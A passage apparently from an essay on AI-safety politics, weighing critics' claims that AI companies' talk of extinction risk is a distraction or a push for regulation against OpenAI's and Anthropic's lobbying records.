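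Torres, writing from the left, shares some of this suspicion. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) sees what appears to be a "coordinated effort" behind the publicity for Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coordinated publicity would not show that Coxon was insincere. As Brennan says of Torres's earlier complaints, every social movement raises money and talks to journalists.

Gebru and Torres think that companies talk about extinction to avoid being held to account, while Sacks thought that Anthropic did so to bring about regulation. The companies' lobbying is the best evidence for deciding between these views. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, opposed California's safety bill the following year, and its president later helped to fund a campaign for lighter rules. This fits Gebru and Torres's suspicion better. Anthropic's record fits Sacks's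 better, but would stop doing so if the company backed a law that cost it more than it cost its rivals.
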